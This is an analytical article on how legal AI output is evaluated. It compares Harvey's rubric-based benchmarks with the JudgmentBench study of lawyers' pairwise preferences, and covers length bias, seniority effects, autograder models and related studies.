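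But LAB does not test a whole workflow in Ranjan and Ma's sense. Its designers broke real client matters into the separate tasks that a partner would give an associate, so no agent has to carry a case from the first memo to the settlement. Blockchain News reports that Harvey has since added contract negotiation tasks that supply internal memos and earlier versions of the contract. These tasks bring LAB somewhat closer to testing a whole workflow.

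LAB also doesn't address the rest of the complaint. It scores every answer against a single rubric, without comparing it to an associate's work, and two language models grade the answers on the Vals AI leaderboard. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) adds that Harvey sells legal AI and that its team chose what counts as good legal work, in consultation with research partners.

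Harvey no longer has to decide how many points each criterion deserves, because failing any of them fails the task. Grupen and colleagues defend this by arguing that a report which finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful. They are right about missed risks, but the criteria also cover formatting, and a partner could fix a badly formatted table in a minute.

The rule makes scores hard to interpret. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but completed barely a quarter of the tasks. Long rubrics account for much of the gap. A model with a 96.3% chance of meeting each of 57 criteria, independently of the others, would meet them all only 12% of the time. A single faulty criterion can also make a task impossible, and Harvey had to remove 17 unsolvable tasks from the 120 that Vals AI uses. To learn whether the remaining misses are trivial or would make a deal fail, someone would have to ask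 experienced partners to read the memos, which is close to what Ranjan and Ma proposed in 2024.

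## Do lawyers' preferences identify better work than a scoring rubric does?

When Ranjan and Ma criticized Harvey's rubrics in 2024, they had no evidence that lawyers' preferences would do better. JudgmentBench, which both helped create, tests whether they do. Yang and colleagues released it in May 2026 and last revised their paper in November. They had practicing lawyers assess the same kinds of AI-written legal work with rubrics and by comparative judgment. The lawyers' preferences did much better than the rubrics on one measure and modestly better on another.

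### How the test works

The researchers took 30 tasks and their rubrics from BigLaw Bench. Sixteen tasks are transactional, such as rewriting an indemnification clause to favor the client. The other 14 are from litigation, such as drafting questions for a first interview with a defendant.

Testing which method better identifies good work requires knowing which work is good, and there is no independent measure of that. Court results are a poor guide, and agreement between assessors is weak evidence, since they might all be responding to neat formatting. Yang and colleagues therefore created the differences in quality themselves and checked which method detected them.

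The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write each document at three levels. Their prompt listed six dimensions (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance) and set all of them to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". "Judgment" meant how decisively the model took positions, and "precision" meant how closely it engaged with the exact wording of the documents. The researchers generated 50 versions at each level for each task so that the result would not depend on a single draft.

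A transactional lawyer with more than 30 years of experience reviewed several ways of creating differences in quality and found those created by prompting realistic for associates' work. The researchers also asked GPT-5.4 to pick the stronger of two documents. It chose "excellent" over "good" 69 times out of 100 and "good" over "intermediate" 67 times, so the levels differ, but not by much. The labels also record only the quality the researchers asked Claude to produce, which a draft may not have reached.

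Fifty-one lawyers took part, with a median of ten years in practice. Eleven worked at two large US law firms and volunteered through their firms' pro bono programs. Snorkel AI, a company that produces data for training and testing AI models, recruited the other 40. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each of the three levels. The lawyer either scored all three documents against the rubric or picked the better document in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. Lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task, so none used both on the same task. In total, they gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 choices between pairs of documents.

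### Two measures of success

The first measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which shows how closely two rankings match. It is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and random rankings average 0. To calculate it for *n* items, take the difference *d* between each item's two ranks, square the differences and add them up:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

If the intended order is excellent, good, intermediate, and the lawyers' order is good, excellent, intermediate, two items are one place off and the third is in the right place. The squared differences in rank add up to 2. With three items, *n*(*n*² − 1) is 24, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/24, or 0.5. Swapping two neighboring items therefore lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. If the lawyers ranked 24 tasks in the intended order and made one such swap in each of six others, the average correlation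 would be 0.90.

The researchers calculated this correlation for each task after combining all the lawyers' assessments. They averaged the rubric scores at each level and used a Bradley-Terry model to combine the preferences. This standard model estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, much as chess ratings do.

The second measure, the pairwise win rate, is the share of individual comparisons in which the document from the higher level won, either because a lawyer preferred it or it got a higher rubric score. Each lawyer's assessment counts separately. Equal rubric scores count as half a win, and guessing would give 0.5.

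| Measure | Preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairwise win rate | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per assessment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Preferences look almost perfect on the first measure, while rubrics look almost useless. On the second measure, lawyers choosing between two documents went against the intended order about a third of the time, and the methods differed by about 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 7 to 19).

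### Why pooling makes such a difference

There were about 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task. If each choice has a 67% chance of matching the intended order, and the lawyers' mistakes are independent, the majority of 17 will match it about 93% of the time. The actual results were close to that, with the combined preferences putting "good" above "intermediate" in 93% of tasks and "excellent" above "good" in 83%.

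The 0.908 correlation therefore depends heavily on how many lawyers took part. Russell Yang, the lead author, said in a talk at Snorkel AI in June 2026 that even if lawyers were right only 51% of the time, the correlation would approach 1 as more of them joined. Matching the reliability that 17 choices per pair gave here would then take roughly 5,000, but the correlation would be just as high.

Pooling lawyers' rubric scores did little to improve the rankings, even with about 17 scores per level. The average scores put "excellent" above "intermediate" in 57% of tasks, which is not clearly different from the result of 30 coin tosses. Having more lawyers score the documents makes the average more stable, but if the rubric does not reward the qualities that separate the documents, the average will settle on the wrong order.

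The pooled figure is relevant to a benchmark with dozens of assessors, but the 67% is more relevant to a law firm that asks one partner to compare two drafts.

### Length and disagreement

People often prefer longer answers, and length seems to have mattered a great deal here. Lawyers favored the higher-level document 17 percentage points more often than they would have by guessing, and about 11 of those points (66%) were associated with differences in length.

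The lawyers may have often chosen the longer document because it was more complete. A memo that covers more of the relevant points usually needs more words, and completeness was one of the six qualities that Claude had to vary. But a lawyer who picked the longer document without reading either could also have matched many of the labels. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the test with documents of equal length.

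In June, Yang suggested checking whether a simple program could distinguish the quality levels by surface features alone, which would mean that they differed in more than quality. The November version of the paper instead reports that a statistical model using only features like word count, sentence length and the number of headings predicted the lawyers' preferences with a score of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

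The lawyers also often disagreed with each other. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task 66.2% of the time. Any two of those lawyers agreed only 55.3% of the time. They usually saw different versions of the documents, which would lower agreement, but 55.3% is also about what one would expect if each lawyer independently had a two-in-three chance of matching the label. This independence makes it more useful to pool their choices, but it also means that the data contain little sign of a shared professional standard beyond a weak common preference for the higher levels.

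### The most senior lawyers

Ma's 2024 proposal relies on senior partners, so the results by experience are awkward for it. The table gives the pairwise win rates.

| Years in practice | Preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4–7 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8–11 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12–15 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16–19 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 55.7% | 50.6% |

Preferences beat rubrics in every group, but the advantage was smallest, at five points, among lawyers with at least 20 years of experience. Those lawyers' preferences matched the intended order only slightly more often than guessing would have.

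When an audience member asked about seniority in June, Yang said the pattern was probably an artifact of the rank correlation, which depends on how many judgments each group made. Yang added that the effect was much more uniform when measured by win rate. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the win rates in the table also fall with experience. But the most senior group had only seven lawyers, so a few unusual people could have produced the result.

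If the pattern is real, very senior lawyers may be worse at this task, perhaps because they read drafts faster. Or they may be better at it and were unimpressed by what Claude wrote when asked for excellent work. A partner who wants a two-page answer might reasonably prefer the "intermediate" memo. The study cannot distinguish these explanations because it counts any departure from the labels as a mistake.

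### Were these rubrics the problem?

The rubrics came from a different project and had a different purpose. The longest has 26 criteria, but some are very short. The rubric for a question about which form to file with a contested proxy statement has only two, so it may not distinguish between the three documents if they all name the right form.

The scores on individual criteria have the same problem. When the researchers compared two documents from different levels on a single criterion, the documents tied about three-quarters of the time. "Excellent" documents beat "intermediate" ones in 14.1% of these comparisons and lost in 10.5%. Most criteria evidently covered something that both documents had or both lacked.

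Yang and colleagues reply that total scores were spread across the whole range, so the rubrics did not fail simply because nearly every document got close to full marks. They also examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and matched 80% of them to one of the six dimensions. But most of those concerned completeness, which leaves much less room for nuance or judgment. In the June talk, Yang said Harvey's experts had written the rubrics with more care than is typical, but agreed that a full answer would require testing the best possible rubrics against preferences.

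That test could well give a different result, because rubrics have worked in other fields. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which rubric scores tracked human judgments well, including one on medical conversations. The JudgmentBench result is strong evidence against using Harvey's 2024 rubrics to rank documents that differ on these six qualities, but much weaker evidence against rubrics in general.

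### False citations

None of the six dimensions covers source fidelity. "Precision" comes closest, but it concerns the wording of the supplied documents, and a model can quote a contract exactly and still invent a case. The study therefore does not show that lawyers catch fabricated law when they choose between outputs. Half of the comparisons took less than two minutes, which left little time to look up a case.

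Harvey's rubrics, in contrast, subtract points for hallucinations, irrelevant material and other faults. When GPT-5.4 applied them, the average deduction rose from 1.9 points for "intermediate" documents to 3.0 for "excellent" ones. The "excellent" documents may have contained more real errors, in which case the rubric was right to mark them down. Or GPT-5.4 may have penalized longer documents for including extra material. The averages combine the different kinds of fault, so they don't show which explanation is correct.

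Removing the deductions raised the share of tasks in which GPT-5.4's rubric scores put "excellent" above "intermediate" from 37% to 83%. For the human lawyers, the same change raised the share only from 57% to 63%.

### What happens when a model does the grading

The researchers tried eight models as autograders, and all eight matched the intended order more often with preferences than with rubrics. Using autograders would save money. The lawyers spent about 242 hours on the study, which would cost $242,000 at $1,000 an hour.

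Some models preferred the higher-level document far more often than the lawyers, who preferred it 67% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred it 89% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 82%. When these two models used rubrics, the figures were 47% and 53%.

Claude's result doesn't show that it judges legal work better than lawyers do. An earlier Claude model wrote the documents, and a related model may just be good at recognizing what Claude does when asked for more depth or nuance. Models are also known to favor their own output in pairwise comparisons. Gemini comes from another company and did nearly as well, so Claude's relation to the model that wrote the documents is probably not the whole explanation. Both models could still be detecting features of the prompt that matter little to a client.

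A better test of an autograder is whether it ranks documents as lawyers do. The average correlation between GPT-5.4's rankings and the lawyers' was only 0.375 for preferences and 0.200 for rubrics. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.611 for preferences, but surface features such as length predicted its choices better than they predicted the lawyers'. It may have agreed with the lawyers partly because it shared their bias toward long documents.

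### A test with answers that people wrote

Preferences were clearer when law professors compared AI answers with their colleagues'. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (2026), Salinas, Frieders and colleagues had 16 contracts professors answer questions that students might ask in office hours. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, choosing the answer they would rather give a student. (Nyarko is an author of this study, but Megan Ma is not; the Sibo Ma listed is a different person.) Answers from two Google systems beat the professors' answers 75% of the time. The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues'. They had written their own answers in about three minutes each, mostly without research, so the AI answers were not compared with their best work. Length was again the textual feature that best predicted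 preference, though the AI answers won more often than the textual features could explain. The separate harm flag is useful because an assessor can prefer an answer and still report that it is dangerous.

### What rubrics still offer

A preference shows which document won, but not why. If a firm learns that its tool loses most comparisons with a rival, it still doesn't know whether to fix the research or the writing. A rubric can show that the tool keeps missing deadlines, and an outsider can check each point. Yang and colleagues accept this, and recommend preferences as the default for legal evaluations, with rubrics when someone needs a diagnosis. Yang advises a firm choosing between vendors to collect preferences from its own lawyers.

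The two methods can also work together. Yang said the team was trying to generate rubrics from lawyers' preferences, so that the criteria would reproduce lawyers' choices. This is close to the last step of Ranjan and Ma's 2024 proposal. This approach could also build a preference for length into the rubric unless the researchers control for it.

Both companies involved have a commercial interest in how people evaluate AI. Harvey provided the tasks and rubrics, Snorkel AI was the data partner, and each has an employee among the authors, as Yang and colleagues disclose. Snorkel also paid the lawyers it recruited, typically $100 to $150 an hour. Harvey had little reason to want this result, because it reflects poorly on its own rubrics. Snorkel's interest is less obvious, since a data company can supply either preferences or rubric scores. The team has published the tasks, scores and code, so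 other researchers can check the analysis.

*LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) describes a larger benchmark that also uses the preference method. Its tasks come from several fields, including civil legal aid and arbitration, and responses are ranked by the pairwise preferences of multiple lawyers. Guha accepts that experts may reasonably disagree about which response is better, and proposes separate leaderboards for individual lawyers. A partner who likes short memos could then see which model writes them best, without relying on other people's average preferences.
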